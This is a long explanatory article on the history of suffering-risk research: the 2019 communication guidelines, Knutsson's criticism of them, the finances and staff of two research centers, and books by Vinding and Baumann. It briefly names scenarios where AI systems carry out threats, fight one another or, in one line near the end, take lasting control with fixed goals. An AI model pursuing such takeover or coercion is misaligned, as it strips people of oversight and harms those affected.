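The checklist that followed included the advice "Model your least sophisticated reader" and an offer of feedback from Jonas Vollmer or Lukas Gloor. Scholars normally write for their best-informed critics, so the advice meant writing for a very different audience. This makes sense for a text that might inspire an attack, since it takes only one reader to carry one out, but applying it to a whole field of ethics would rule out a good deal of ordinary philosophy.

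### Beckstead's text

According to the foundation, Beckstead wrote his guidelines in response to its own. The 3 July version of *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) mainly addressed effective altruist organizations that write about these subjects. Open Philanthropy, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute endorsed the text, as did Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Beckstead did not intend it for publication, and readers had to ask permission to share it.

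His main request was that longtermists acknowledge that the future might be highly suboptimal, and might even contain great suffering, if humanity avoids premature extinction. Possible causes he named included failures of AI alignment, conflict between AI systems, and a single world power with bad principles. He asked writers not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, or that survival guarantees a nearly ideal future, unless they were deliberately arguing for those views. He also asked them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many happy generations to exist, or that future lives will be good on average. He suggested that they could also mention ways to improve the future that don't focus on extinction, such as preventing an AI arms race.

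Beckstead put in bold the request that mattered most to the foundation, which was to discuss ideas for mitigating astronomical harms. He attached three conditions: the writer should find this comfortable and plausibly helpful, the audience should be receptive (for instance, because it is advanced and unusually open to strange ideas), and the writer should follow the foundation's guidelines. A willing writer could easily meet these conditions, but anyone who felt uncomfortable could decline without breaking the agreement.

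Beckstead also recommended ideas that work against extremism, including moral uncertainty and the unilateralist's curse, and noted that talk of "cosmic and world-historical importance" close to consequentialism carries its own risks. So he did not treat fanaticism as a problem only for pessimists. But the foundation asked pessimists to say less about how bad the future could be, and Beckstead made no similar request of optimists about how valuable it could be.

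He put truth before cooperation, as the foundation had put honesty first. He thought nobody should treat an idea as more plausible than they believed it was, cite work that didn't deserve it, or support a proposal they found unpromising.

Both documents had nearly the same statement against violence, which excluded people who commit or advocate severe violence that is plainly wrong by common-sense standards. Beckstead gave robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause as an example that crosses the line. Stealing a laptop for such a cause doesn't cross it because the act isn't violent, and neither does shoving someone at a conference, because the violence isn't severe. The case of an activist who breaks into a factory farm and badly injures a guard in self-defence is too unclear for the rule to cover. Beckstead added that many acts that don't cross the line are still wrong. Both texts included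 requests to report advocates of violence and to tell a named contact about anyone seriously considering it.

### What each side gave and got

On 18 July 2019 Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's co-directors, sent both documents to Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute. Knutsson (2019) later published part of the accompanying message. Torges wrote that the foundation would now promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but that the discussion would improve because more widely read texts would take its perspective into account. He called it a "win-win outcome". The message and the foundation's review of 2019 together give a fairly clear picture of the exchange:

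| | The foundation's side | Beckstead and the wider longtermist community |
|---|---|---|
| Public writing | Gave up some pessimistic writing and agreed to present opposing views | Agreed to acknowledge bad futures and to state contested assumptions |
| Influential texts | Got to comment on key 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk | Gave access to the drafts |
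| Workshops | Organized three in 2019 and got the attention of experienced researchers | Gave their time, and Beckstead invited a number of people to the one in May |
| Money | Got $1 million over two years for research, operations and grantmaking | Open Philanthropy gave the grant in July |
| Security | Gave a commitment to act against advocates of violence | Got some protection against sabotage and scandal |

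The grant was large for the foundation. It averaged $500,000 a year, and the budget for 2020 was $994,000.

The foundation held the first workshop in Berlin in March, for junior researchers, and the last near London in November, for a mixed group. The most ambitious, "Preventing disvalue from AI", took place in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. It was attended by 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. People who accept such an invitation are probably sympathetic already, but their attendance was still progress because few outsiders had taken up the subject.

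People had tended to hear two claims together. The first is that the future might contain astronomical suffering, and that people should try to prevent it. The second is that the future will be bad on balance, which can suggest that extinction would be better. A researcher who has devoted a career to preventing extinction can easily accept the first claim but will resist the second, and may avoid the whole subject if one seems to lead to the other. By promising to say less about the second claim, the foundation made it safer for others to discuss the first. Beckstead made this link explicit in his third condition, recommending the discussion of remedies only to writers who followed the foundation's rules.

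Practical questions also attract people with different values. Two researchers can disagree about whether any amount of happiness makes up for torture and still work together on preventing AI systems from carrying out threats.

The guidelines' own contribution is harder to establish. The foundation had been moving from advocacy to research for years, and the May workshop took place before Beckstead finished his text. The guidelines may therefore have resulted from growing trust as much as they caused it. They also kept some of the old reticence, because the foundation advised writers to circulate risky material privately. If the guidelines did make the discussion more open, they did so mainly by giving other people a reason to join in.

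### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson published his criticism on 16 October 2019 in a longer essay on effective altruism that he had begun in 2017. He saw the agreement as an attempt to suppress certain ideas about ethics, arranged privately between people with a stake in the matter. The following is his account, most of which the foundation has not answered in detail.

Knutsson objected first to the content. The foundation's managers discouraged the view that the future will probably be bad on balance, and suggested that its defenders cite people who reject it. Beckstead, whose dissertation was on the list, had argued nearly the opposite. Several of the other suggested authors had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. Knutsson thought this violated the scientific ideal of letting ideas compete. He recalled, though not with certainty, that Gloor and MacAskill had earlier tried to reach a private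 compromise, discussing whether effective altruists might agree to count suffering as two or three times as important as happiness. He didn't know whether they had agreed on anything, but he thought nobody should settle such questions behind the scenes.

Knutsson also described pressure on academics. He understood the guidelines to bind people the foundation employed or funded, but he said it wanted university researchers to follow them too. He said he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them.

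On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, the paper linked beside the foundation's first rule. A journal had already accepted the paper, which is about a standard objection to negative utilitarianism, that if only suffering counts, it would be right to destroy the world painlessly. Knutsson replied that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it implies we should kill everyone and replace them if the newcomers would have more well-being in total. He refused to change the paper, and Torges did not press him. On 29 July Knutsson asked the institute to remove him from its website.

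Knutsson gave two further examples. He mentioned to Torges that a philosophy professor was giving a seminar on whether human extinction might be good overall, and Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson did not know what Torges had said, and wrote that a simple warning about extremists would have been fine. In September, someone asked on the EA Forum how utilitarians feel about thought experiments in which happier beings replace humanity. Vollmer, who had spoken with that person beforehand, told Knutsson that he might have discouraged the post if it had used the phrase "world destruction".

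Beckstead was one of two people who investigated the $1 million grant for Open Philanthropy, and the foundation received it in the same month that Knutsson saw the guidelines. From a conversation with one of the foundation's managers, Knutsson gathered that the foundation might not have received the grant without the guidelines. He asked whether part of the grant's function was to silence pessimistic views.

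Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole motive, because the other side also promoted moral theories that can justify killing. His philosophical point is fair, but the practical dangers differ. A lone extremist who wants to replace humanity with happier beings would have to be able to create them, while one who only wants to end suffering might think destruction is enough. The foundation could reasonably worry more about the second extremist without wanting to protect a rival theory.

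The evidence for his account is uneven. The two documents match his description of them, and he quoted Torges's messages directly. The link between the guidelines and the grant rests on his report of a conversation. His claims about Beckstead's motives are guesses, some of which he presented as possibilities. He also had an interest in the matter because the guidelines discouraged a paper he had written. He published without first asking most of the people he criticized for comment, partly because he feared for his safety and partly because he didn't expect honest answers. But he said he ascribed no malice to anyone at the foundation, and described Torges as a nice person who wanted to help those who suffer.

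Knutsson was not the only academic with reservations. In another message, Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson was uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines because of his university position, "similar to GPI's reservations". GPI is presumably the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which is not among the endorsers of Beckstead's text. A charity can reasonably coordinate its public messages, but when a university researcher agrees to do so, readers have reason to wonder what is missing from the research.

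### Replies and questions left open

Knutsson wrote to both organizations in the autumn of 2019. He paraphrased their answers because neither had given him permission to publish them. In the exchange with the foundation that Knutsson (2019) described, Torges replied that he couldn't share further information, and later that the foundation was not interested in discussing the issue with him. In the emails that Knutsson (2019) published that November, he put several questions to Open Philanthropy:

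- Did the grant depend, explicitly or implicitly, on the foundation writing or distributing guidelines?
- Had anyone at Open Philanthropy told the foundation that guidelines would make a grant likelier or larger?
- Had Beckstead influenced the foundation's text, and if so, was he acting as an employee or privately?
- Had Open Philanthropy tried to influence what other grant recipients say about ethics or the future?

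A communications officer replied twice that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add beyond its web page about the grant. According to Knutsson, the page did not answer the questions. In January 2020 he wrote to Beckstead directly, and by the end of the month he had seen no reply.

The foundation's documents partly answer the third question. In its review of 2019, it wrote that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines, and a footnote in its text credits him with the examples about violence. So he did contribute, but this doesn't show that he shaped the passages on pessimism. In the same review, the foundation wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. That comes close to saying that the guidelines helped to win the grant, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy demanded them.

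The foundation listed its handling of the guidelines among its mistakes of the year. It had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and it thought it should have published the full text sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019), another version of the same review, explains part of the delay. The foundation was waiting to hear whether the supporters of Beckstead's text wanted to publish it, and planned to release its own guidelines at the same time. Both texts became public around the end of 2019.

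By then people were already arguing about this on the EA Forum, where the foundation had posted its review of 2019. One commenter had known about the foundation's guidelines but not about Beckstead's, and was pleased to learn that both sides had made concessions. On reflection, the commenter still found the trade "a bit asymmetric", because classical utilitarians can easily mention astronomical suffering, which they already agree would be terrible, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. The commenter had not yet seen Beckstead's text, and asked whether he named any suffering-focused views, such as negative utilitarianism.

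Beckstead did not name negative utilitarianism, but he did ask writers to flag the assumption that creating happy generations is very valuable, which many suffering-focused people reject. Another difference supports the objection. The foundation suggested its side cite opposing philosophers in public, whereas Beckstead listed four texts on s-risks and related priorities as background reading to help his colleagues apply the guidelines.

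A representative of the foundation replied that the two sets were fairly similar, since both asked people to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's important arguments and to represent their own views honestly. Most of the feedback had been positive. The representative also argued that effective altruists find balanced writing more convincing, and that the foundation's recent workshops and drafts had received far more engagement than its older moral advocacy. The foundation had published the guidelines by the time of this reply, and the commenter accepted that the deal might be fair after all. The foundation gave up little and gained a lot from the perspective of someone who mainly wanted more people to work on preventing s-risks, but the deal may have been a bad bargain for someone who thought it important to persuade people of suffering-focused ethics. The commenter suggested that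 two separate organizations might be best, one for s-risks and one for the ethics.

The commenter also asked whether the guidelines would discourage someone from arguing that other causes deserve more attention than extinction, or from advocating voluntary extinction. The representative answered briefly that the first seemed fine, but that the second might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing.

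### The review that kept moving

The foundation had promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020 and said it might adjust the guidelines or, in the worst case, drop them. By then it had combined its work on s-risks under the name Center on Long-Term Risk. The center's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* says that staff had postponed the evaluation by a few months.

A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reported that the Center had extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022, after talking to staff at Open Philanthropy. The Center had not put as much effort into evaluating the question as it wanted, so it planned a more thorough review that year. Depending on the result, it might try podcasts, public talks and more posts on the EA Forum.

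The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) does not mention the guidelines or the promised review. Jesse Clifton, the Center's executive director, did not mention them either in an overview of its work in 2023. It is therefore unclear whether the thorough review took place, or whether the guidelines still apply to anyone.

The caution continued after 2019. In a note to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that they considered "raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful" and had left much of their research unpublished. They repeated the note in 2022 and added that careful communication limited how they could reach new people. Their caution went further than the guidelines, which had encouraged people to write publicly about practical ways to reduce s-risks.

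## The organizations, their money and what they publish

The Effective Altruism Foundation, which had negotiated the guidelines with Beckstead, closed in 2025. By then its research on s-risks had moved to an independent charity in London, the Center on Long-Term Risk. The much smaller Center for Reducing Suffering openly makes the moral arguments that the foundation had agreed to handle more cautiously. Both centers run courses that members of the public can apply to, but the Center on Long-Term Risk still keeps much of its research private.

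### From a student group to a London charity

The Center on Long-Term Risk says it began as a student group in Switzerland in 2011. When the Foundational Research Institute started in July 2013, volunteers did all the work, so it had no expenses that year. In 2014 it spent $28,422, according to *Transparency* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk's web page about its finances.

For years, research on s-risks was one of many projects at the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent of the Foundational Research Institute. In 2018 the foundation raised about $5.2 million for charities from professional poker players, and a ballot initiative it launched increased Zurich's yearly budget for development aid from $3 million to $8 million. In 2019 it moved from Berlin to London, made s-risks its main concern, and decided to put all its work on them under one new name that, like the old ones, doesn't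 mention suffering. Its managers thought that "Foundational Research Institute" sounded too grandiose, and that people too easily confused the foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The Center on Long-Term Risk grew quickly at first. Its 2020 budget of $994,000, for about seven full-time staff, was 35 times what the institute had spent in 2014. For 2021 it planned a budget of $1.83 million and nearly fourteen staff. It registered as a British charity in July 2021 and took over the research from its Swiss parent at the end of that year. The parent kept collecting donations for the Center until 2024, when it began to liquidate and passed money to the Center.

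### Who pays

The Center on Long-Term Risk names four institutional donors: Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit known as Polaris Ventures until early 2025; Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving; the Survival and Flourishing Fund; and Community Foundation Ireland. Individuals also donate. The totals below come from the audited accounts in its *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) and *Annual report and financial statements* (2024).

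| Period | Income | Spending | Income from related parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million | £2.73 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million | £1.63 million |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million | £0.47 million |

"Related parties" is an accounting term for people and organizations with close ties to a charity, such as its trustees. They supplied about 81% of the Center's income in the first period, 54% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Income from everyone else rose from £0.64 million to £1.41 million and then to £1.84 million. Outsiders may have become more willing to pay for work on s-risks. But some of the change could come from how donors were classified, because the chair of the board resigned in July 2023, and a donor who counts as a related party under one board may not under the next.

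Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk worried early on about depending on a few donors. In 2021 about $1.24 million came from one nonprofit funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warned that it might have serious difficulty continuing its work without that support. Its staff also advised the funder on grants. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported that, partly on their recommendation, the funder committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave $3 million for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and invested in the AI company Anthropic. These sums were far larger than the Center on Long-Term Risk's own budget, and the two grants supported research on cooperation that people can take up without any special interest in s-risks.

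The Center ran short of money at the end of 2022, which it attributed to "recent events" that it did not name. It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts so that the reserves would last six months. The Center estimated that it needed $750,000 to extend this to nine months and $2.17 million to reach a year. It finished 2023 with a surplus of £1.04 million. More than half of that year's income came from related parties, so much of the recovery was probably due to people and organizations already close to the Center.

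Total spending is a poor guide to how much research the Center did. In 2024 it spent about £1 million on rent, maintenance, depreciation and restoring its old premises, compared with £857,000 on staff. Most of the £1 million was for an office it gave up that year. Staff costs were 9% lower than in 2023, even though total spending rose.

The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for 2026, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It wanted to hire up to three researchers for experiments on AI models, one for conceptual work, and a coordinator for its courses and contacts. The money would also pay for computing and help keep a year's expenses in reserve.

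### A second organization for the moral argument

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which works on suffering-focused ethics as well as s-risks. It gives away its books and essays, and in late 2025 it started a weekly newsletter. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) wrote in an appeal for donations that its budget had usually been about $125,000 a year. After four people joined, it had a team of seven. These figures confused one reader, since $125,000 would be a single salary at some organizations. A co-founder explained that pay was moderate and that many of the seven worked part-time, so the team was equivalent to about five full-time staff. The co-founder did not need a regular salary.

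Individual donors provide all of the Center for Reducing Suffering's funding. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it set a target of $200,000 for the following year. Half of that would keep its key staff, and the full amount would support the equivalent of three full-time people. It was also looking into grants from outside funders. Until it gets one, no large institution can attach conditions to its money, which was Knutsson's worry about the foundation's $1 million grant. But it has very little money. The Center on Long-Term Risk spent about 25 times as much in 2024 as the Center for Reducing Suffering had usually spent in a year.

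The two centers resemble the separate organizations that a commenter suggested in 2019, although there is no sign that they planned this together. The Center on Long-Term Risk mainly does technical research on AI. Its *2025 Plans* assigned most of the center's research effort to experiments on language models that outsiders could easily understand and assess. The center hoped to build a reputation with AI companies and safety researchers, because many of its ideas for reducing s-risks will work only if those groups adopt them. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues in public that preventing suffering should come first, and teaches a course on the subject.

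The division also suits people who think the moral question is the important one, because they can work on it without endangering anyone else's relations with AI companies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the CLR Fundamentals Program* recommends the smaller group's fellowship to people whose interest in s-risks goes beyond the Center's own priorities.

The split is only partial. The Center for Reducing Suffering also publishes on s-risks, and Baumann has been a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk since December 2021 and is one of the three managers of its grant fund. The moral argument again has a separate organization, which has far fewer resources than the technical work.

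### Courses and fellowships

In 2019 people mostly entered the field through personal contacts. The foundation held workshops, sent its first research newsletter to about 70 researchers, and discussed ideas in a private online workspace. In 2020 the Center started a summer fellowship, in which newcomers do a research project with a mentor. It received 67 applications and made 11 offers. All 11 accepted, though two postponed until 2021. The Center hired at least four people as a direct result of the fellowship.

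The following year it added an introductory course for people who wanted to learn its ideas before doing any research. Where the numbers are known, they are small:

| Year | People on introductory courses | Summer fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No course | 9 |
| 2021 | About 30, in two seminars | 14 |
| 2022 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2023 | 24 | 10 |
| 2024 | 23 | 10 |
| 2025 | Unknown | 4 |

The Center reduced its number of fellows to four in 2025, despite receiving a record number of applications. It chose a small group so that it could be selective and give each person good supervision.

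The introductory courses have gradually become less tied to one social circle. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk described its six-week course as a way for "interested effective altruists" to catch up with its thinking. A later version, advertised in *CLR Foundations Course*, was mainly for people who had talked with the Center about s-risks for less than ten hours. That threshold makes sense only if people in the field learn a good deal by talking to insiders. The course makes some of that knowledge available to people who don't know any insiders.

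Tristan Cook was a summer fellow in 2021 and became the Center's managing director in 2025. Niels Warncke received £3,200 in May 2024 for a joint project with staff, then started a fellowship, and by the end of 2025 was leading the Center's experimental research. Other former fellows have gone to work at organizations that do not specialize in s-risks, such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities.

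Grants also help newcomers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists 46 of them, including $251,060 to the University of Michigan for research on bargaining and £1,200 for a project on AI agents. A few recipients asked to remain anonymous. Their grants include tuition fees and a stipend for career planning, which people may want to keep private for ordinary reasons, though the anonymity could also reflect the earlier reluctance to discuss these risks.

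The Center for Reducing Suffering now offers similar programmes. *Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) S-Risk Introductory Fellowship applications are open!* (Roy-Stang, 2025) announced its second introductory fellowship, to run online for six weeks from February 2026. The center's *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics* describes a free course with 50 to 60 places, held that July and August. If the places were filled, the course was about twice the size of the larger group's introductory courses in 2023 and 2024. Suffering-focused ethics, the subject the foundation had treated most carefully in 2019, may therefore now have the bigger classes.

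### Departures

The Center is so small that it can lose a whole line of work when one person is absent. In 2021 it made less progress than planned on the risks from malevolent people because a key researcher was ill for most of the year. In 2023 three staff members left, including those who ran its courses and outreach, and uncertain funding delayed the search for a replacement. Clifton reported that, as a result, the number of people working on s-risks grew slowly.

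More people left over the next two years. The Center had two directors of operations in 2024, and both had left senior management by the end of the year. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025 and became an adviser. Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director, but Taylor left that August. By then the Center had cut back its community work again, and its plans for 2026 included hiring someone to rebuild that work.

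The Center survived all this, and in 2025 it still ran its fellowship and had more than a year's expenses in reserve. Its board changed less than its staff. Four of the five trustees, Baumann, Daniel, Torges and Vollmer, had been working on s-risks since the 2010s. Their long involvement gives the Center some stability, but it also means the field still relies heavily on the people who started it.

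### What stays private

The foundation gave participants in its 2019 workshops nine internal articles and working papers. That year it also admitted that it had written less than it intended, both for publication and for colleagues. The Center had not shared "a significant majority" of its 2022 research with its intended audience. In 2023 most of its work on bargaining between AI systems was not public, and Clifton wrote that it had built up "a lot of research debt", meaning results that nobody had yet turned into something others could use.

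The 2025 review describes staff research on "strategic readiness", which covers when and how to act against s-risks and which actions might backfire. Staff summarized some of this work in a public memo, but wrote that much of it "remains non-public".

The Center has given several reasons for not publishing, most of them mundane. Some research was unfinished, and two researchers had many ideas they hadn't written up. Other work was meant only to help the Center choose its priorities. Staff also sent some documents directly to the few outside researchers who could use them.

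The only stated reason that concerns danger is the warning in 2021 and 2022 that drawing attention to s-risks might do harm. Staff didn't explain what the harm would be, and it could be any of several long-feared outcomes, from encouraging threats to inspiring violence. They evidently took information hazards in general seriously, since one researcher planned to model how such hazards spread.

They did not repeat that warning in the 2025 review, and they gave no direct reason for keeping the strategic readiness research private. They came closest in a footnote, where they wrote that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks can have unintended consequences, so the research is meant to help them tell whether a measure would help or make things worse. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't explain why they kept it private. Perhaps they feared that an AI company would adopt a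 proposal before it had been fully tested. They also wrote that the work had mainly supported the Center's other research, so they may have seen little demand for it elsewhere.

Outsiders find it hard to judge research they can't read. In 2021 the Center had no systematic evaluation of its research by outside experts, though it later sought comments on drafts and submitted papers to journals and conferences. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a testimonial for the 2022 fundraiser that he was glad someone was doing the Center's job. But he had seen only "small amounts of legible-to-me progress" and thought some of its effort went into obvious dead ends. Publication does not guarantee feedback. Few people responded to a series of posts on conflict between AI systems that the Center published in 2022.

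In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk still had a group of links called "Fundamentals" in its website's main menu, which led to its case for suffering-focused ethics, its essay on astronomical suffering and an introduction to reducing s-risks. By June the Center had removed that group and added links to its two AI research agendas. The essays may well still be online.

This fits the plan to win the confidence of AI companies, though it may have been only a redesign. But in its call for summer fellows that spring, the Center on Long-Term Risk openly stated that it wanted to reduce s-risks and find out how AI systems might acquire traits such as sadism. The Center's *Transparency* (2021) opened with a commitment to being "as transparent as possible" about its activities. By October 2026 that sentence was gone, but the page still listed the Center's recent budgets and main donors.

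## Books and introductions for general readers

Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann, the founders of the Center for Reducing Suffering, have each written a book on the subject that is free to download. Vinding's, from 2020, makes the moral case for putting suffering first, and Baumann's, from 2022, is about s-risks themselves. Before that, newcomers had to piece the subject together from essays and recorded talks.

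### Vinding's moral case

Early in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020), Vinding imagines an offer of $100 in exchange for an hour of someone else's torture. Few people would think it defensible to accept. He then reverses the case, so that giving up $100 would prevent an hour of torture. People feel much less obliged to pay the $100 than to refuse it, though both cases are a choice between $100 and an hour of torture. Vinding considers the objection that losing $100 hurts more than gaining $100 helps, and answers that a person who happened to have $100 less would still refuse the first offer.

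A classical utilitarian could accept all of this, since it supports a strong duty to prevent torture but doesn't show that suffering matters more than happiness. Vinding's next example is more divisive. In it, the future holds 10^32 people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy and the other 10^24 live in extreme suffering. The number suffering is more than a hundred trillion times Earth's present population. Vinding doubts that anything could justify creating such a future.

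He also thought a very bad future might be likely, and cited an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that settling space would lead to continual war. Less than a year earlier, the Effective Altruism Foundation had asked people on its side to write less in this way. Thomas Metzinger endorsed Vinding's book. The foundation had linked to Metzinger's essay on anti-natalism beside its rule about extinction.

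The book fits the foundation's advice in one respect, because its longest chapter, at more than forty pages, deals with objections. But Vinding's aim is to answer them, and one reader's *Short Review on Part I* describes the first eight chapters as an "impressively long list" of arguments and counter-arguments in favour of his view. A nine-page chapter near the end covers s-risks.

Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian. He recalls rejecting suffering-focused arguments mainly because he shied away from the issue, and giving almost no thought to how bad suffering can get. Similar avoidance may explain some of the early silence about s-risks.

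Vinding's case against violence, in a chapter on cooperation, relies partly on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players meet repeatedly. The winning strategy was to cooperate at first, continue as long as the other player did, and defect if the other defected. When Axelrod added random mistakes, the strategy did better if it still cooperated in 10% of the cases where it would otherwise have defected. These results are less relevant to someone like the Palm Springs bomber, who expected no further interactions. Vinding's other argument, that aggression drives away people who might have helped to reduce suffering, applies even to a single attack. He concludes that strict non-aggression is "generally advisable", though he would allow defence against an aggressor. Both arguments are about consequences, so they may not persuade a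 reader who expects violence to work.

### A single introduction to s-risks

Baumann announced his book *Avoiding the Worst* in an October 2022 EA Forum post, *New book on s-risks*. He wrote it mainly for longtermist effective altruists, because he thought they somewhat neglected s-risks and because "a single, comprehensive introduction to s-risks did not yet exist". In *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, a Sentientism interview about the book, he called himself "just a random guy on the internet" who had managed to write the first book on the topic, and he thought futures with astronomical suffering deserved at least one.

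Baumann's book has 105 pages. The audiobook lasts 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the chapter on whether to focus on reducing suffering takes up less than twelve minutes of it. Baumann assumes that his readers already care about all sentient beings and leaves the full argument for doing so to other writers. Longtermists who would give up on Vinding's book after a few pages could finish this one.

Baumann keeps his earlier division into agential, incidental and natural s-risks, and adds three more distinctions, which Mat Rozas describes in *Review of the book* (2023). S-risks may affect humans, other animals or artificial beings. People can influence some of them but not others, such as suffering in unreachable parts of the universe, and Baumann would ignore those that people cannot influence. Some are known, while others are as hard to imagine now as nuclear war was in ancient Greece. In the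 interview he suggested that the unknown ones may be the most worrying. Nobody can design a specific defence against an unknown danger, which helps explain why he prefers broad remedies.

The argument for prioritizing s-risks starts from the longtermist point that the future may contain a vast number of individuals. Baumann adds that when someone lives matters no more morally than where they live, and he multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size. He puts the probability of an s-risk at at least 0.001. At that probability, if an s-risk would involve, for illustration, a million times as much suffering as the world contains now, the expected amount is a thousand times the current amount.

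He acknowledges that people can hardly predict how their actions will affect the far future, and that many others will also be trying to shape it, so present efforts could have no lasting effect. He replies that pioneering work in such a neglected area is very likely to be effective. This is the weakest step in his argument, because easy opportunities may remain when few people have worked on a problem, but that doesn't show which actions will still have the intended effect centuries later.

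### Risk factors and remedies

One chapter shares its title with *Risk factors for s-risks*, an article that Baumann wrote in 2019. A risk factor is something that makes a disaster likelier or worse without being a disaster itself, as weak government does when an earthquake strikes. Baumann named four:

- Advanced technology, especially for settling space, because without it nobody could create suffering on an astronomical scale.
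- A lack of effort to prevent s-risks. People may be unaware of them, competitors may be racing each other, or the powerful may not care.
- Inadequate security against people or AI systems that want to do harm.
- Values so different, or so opposed, that factions can't compromise.

He guessed that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in one respect can make up for failures in another. For example, if few people cared about suffering but the government gave some weight to every group's concerns, a small minority might still win protections that required little sacrifice from others, comparable to better methods of stunning animals before slaughter. He also thought that strong defences might be more dangerous than strong weapons, because outsiders could not invade a well-defended territory to stop its ruler from tormenting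 the beings inside it.

Baumann counted unawareness among the risk factors, writing that s-risks are clearly far more likely if "the relevant actors aren't aware of them". This is a reason to inform whoever builds powerful AI systems, and a weaker reason to inform everybody, since a private briefing might be enough. But nobody knows in advance who the relevant actors will be, and a cheap book can reach people who would never see a private document.

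In the interview, Baumann addressed some of the old worries about discussing s-risks. He called antinatalism, as a way to rule out s-risks altogether, the "most nuclear option of all" and said it was toxic, counterproductive and would trigger an enormous backlash. He subscribes to suffering-focused ethics but wouldn't say that only suffering matters, and he warned against fanaticism about any one value. He also found it tricky to give examples, because any specific scenario may sound speculative or absurd, and suggested that people who wanted something concrete could watch *Black Mirror*.

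Baumann's remedies are moderate too. He recommends more research and a larger movement, so that people can act more effectively later. He also wants to improve political institutions, for instance by gradually replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones, which he expects to reduce conflict and instability. He gives more attention to moral advocacy, especially persuading people to care about every sentient being. He warns that this could backfire if it provoked conflict or gave future agents the wrong values, although Rozas thinks such outcomes are much less plausible than good ones. Baumann thinks halting technological progress is unrealistic, so he wants work on AI safety and moral concern to keep up with it.

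As he said, many of these measures would improve the world from almost any point of view. That makes them easy to support, but it also means many people already work on them for other reasons, so the shortage of s-risk researchers is weak evidence that the measures are neglected.

Rozas praised the book but found its definition of s-risks too restrictive, because it leaves out factory farming. He also raised a variant of the pinprick problem. If people settled the universe and everyone had a wonderful life apart from a few minutes of mild discomfort, the total suffering would make this future count as a very serious s-risk. Measuring average well-being, or counting the lives that contain more bad than good, would avoid this problem, but Rozas admitted that these alternatives have unpalatable implications too.

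### S-risks in general guides to longtermism

The best-known longtermist books discuss terrible futures under other names. S-risk researchers commented on a draft of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). The book is mostly about extinction, but Ord also counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe. He sorts dystopias by whether nobody, a few people or most people want them. An oppressive world with little pain would fit Ord's category of dystopia but not Baumann's category of s-risks.

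William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has a chapter on whether the future will be good or bad. A central reason for his optimism is that people sometimes do things because they are good, but rarely because they are bad. This is a fair reason to doubt that anyone will create astronomical suffering out of malice, but it is less reassuring about incidental s-risks, which require no malice.

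The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide uses both books mainly for background, citing MacAskill on how many beings the future might contain and Ord on the dangers of misaligned AI. The guide is more technical than Baumann's book and focuses more on AI. It also has a better answer to the problem of prediction. Some states of the world may last for a very long time once they begin, for example if an AI system with fixed goals takes control. Preventing such a state requires predicting only the events that lead up to it, which may happen fairly soon. It still requires knowing which lasting states are likely to produce s-risks, which the Center concedes may be very hard.

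The guide qualifies the argument that people who care mainly about suffering should support AI alignment. A system with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without preventing its suffering, and a malevolent person could misuse an obedient system. A near miss in alignment, such as a flipped sign in the system's objective, is another danger. The Center therefore considers alignment work unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. It is also cautious about promoting suffering-focused ethics, because of the risk of naive consequentialism that the foundation had warned about in 2019.

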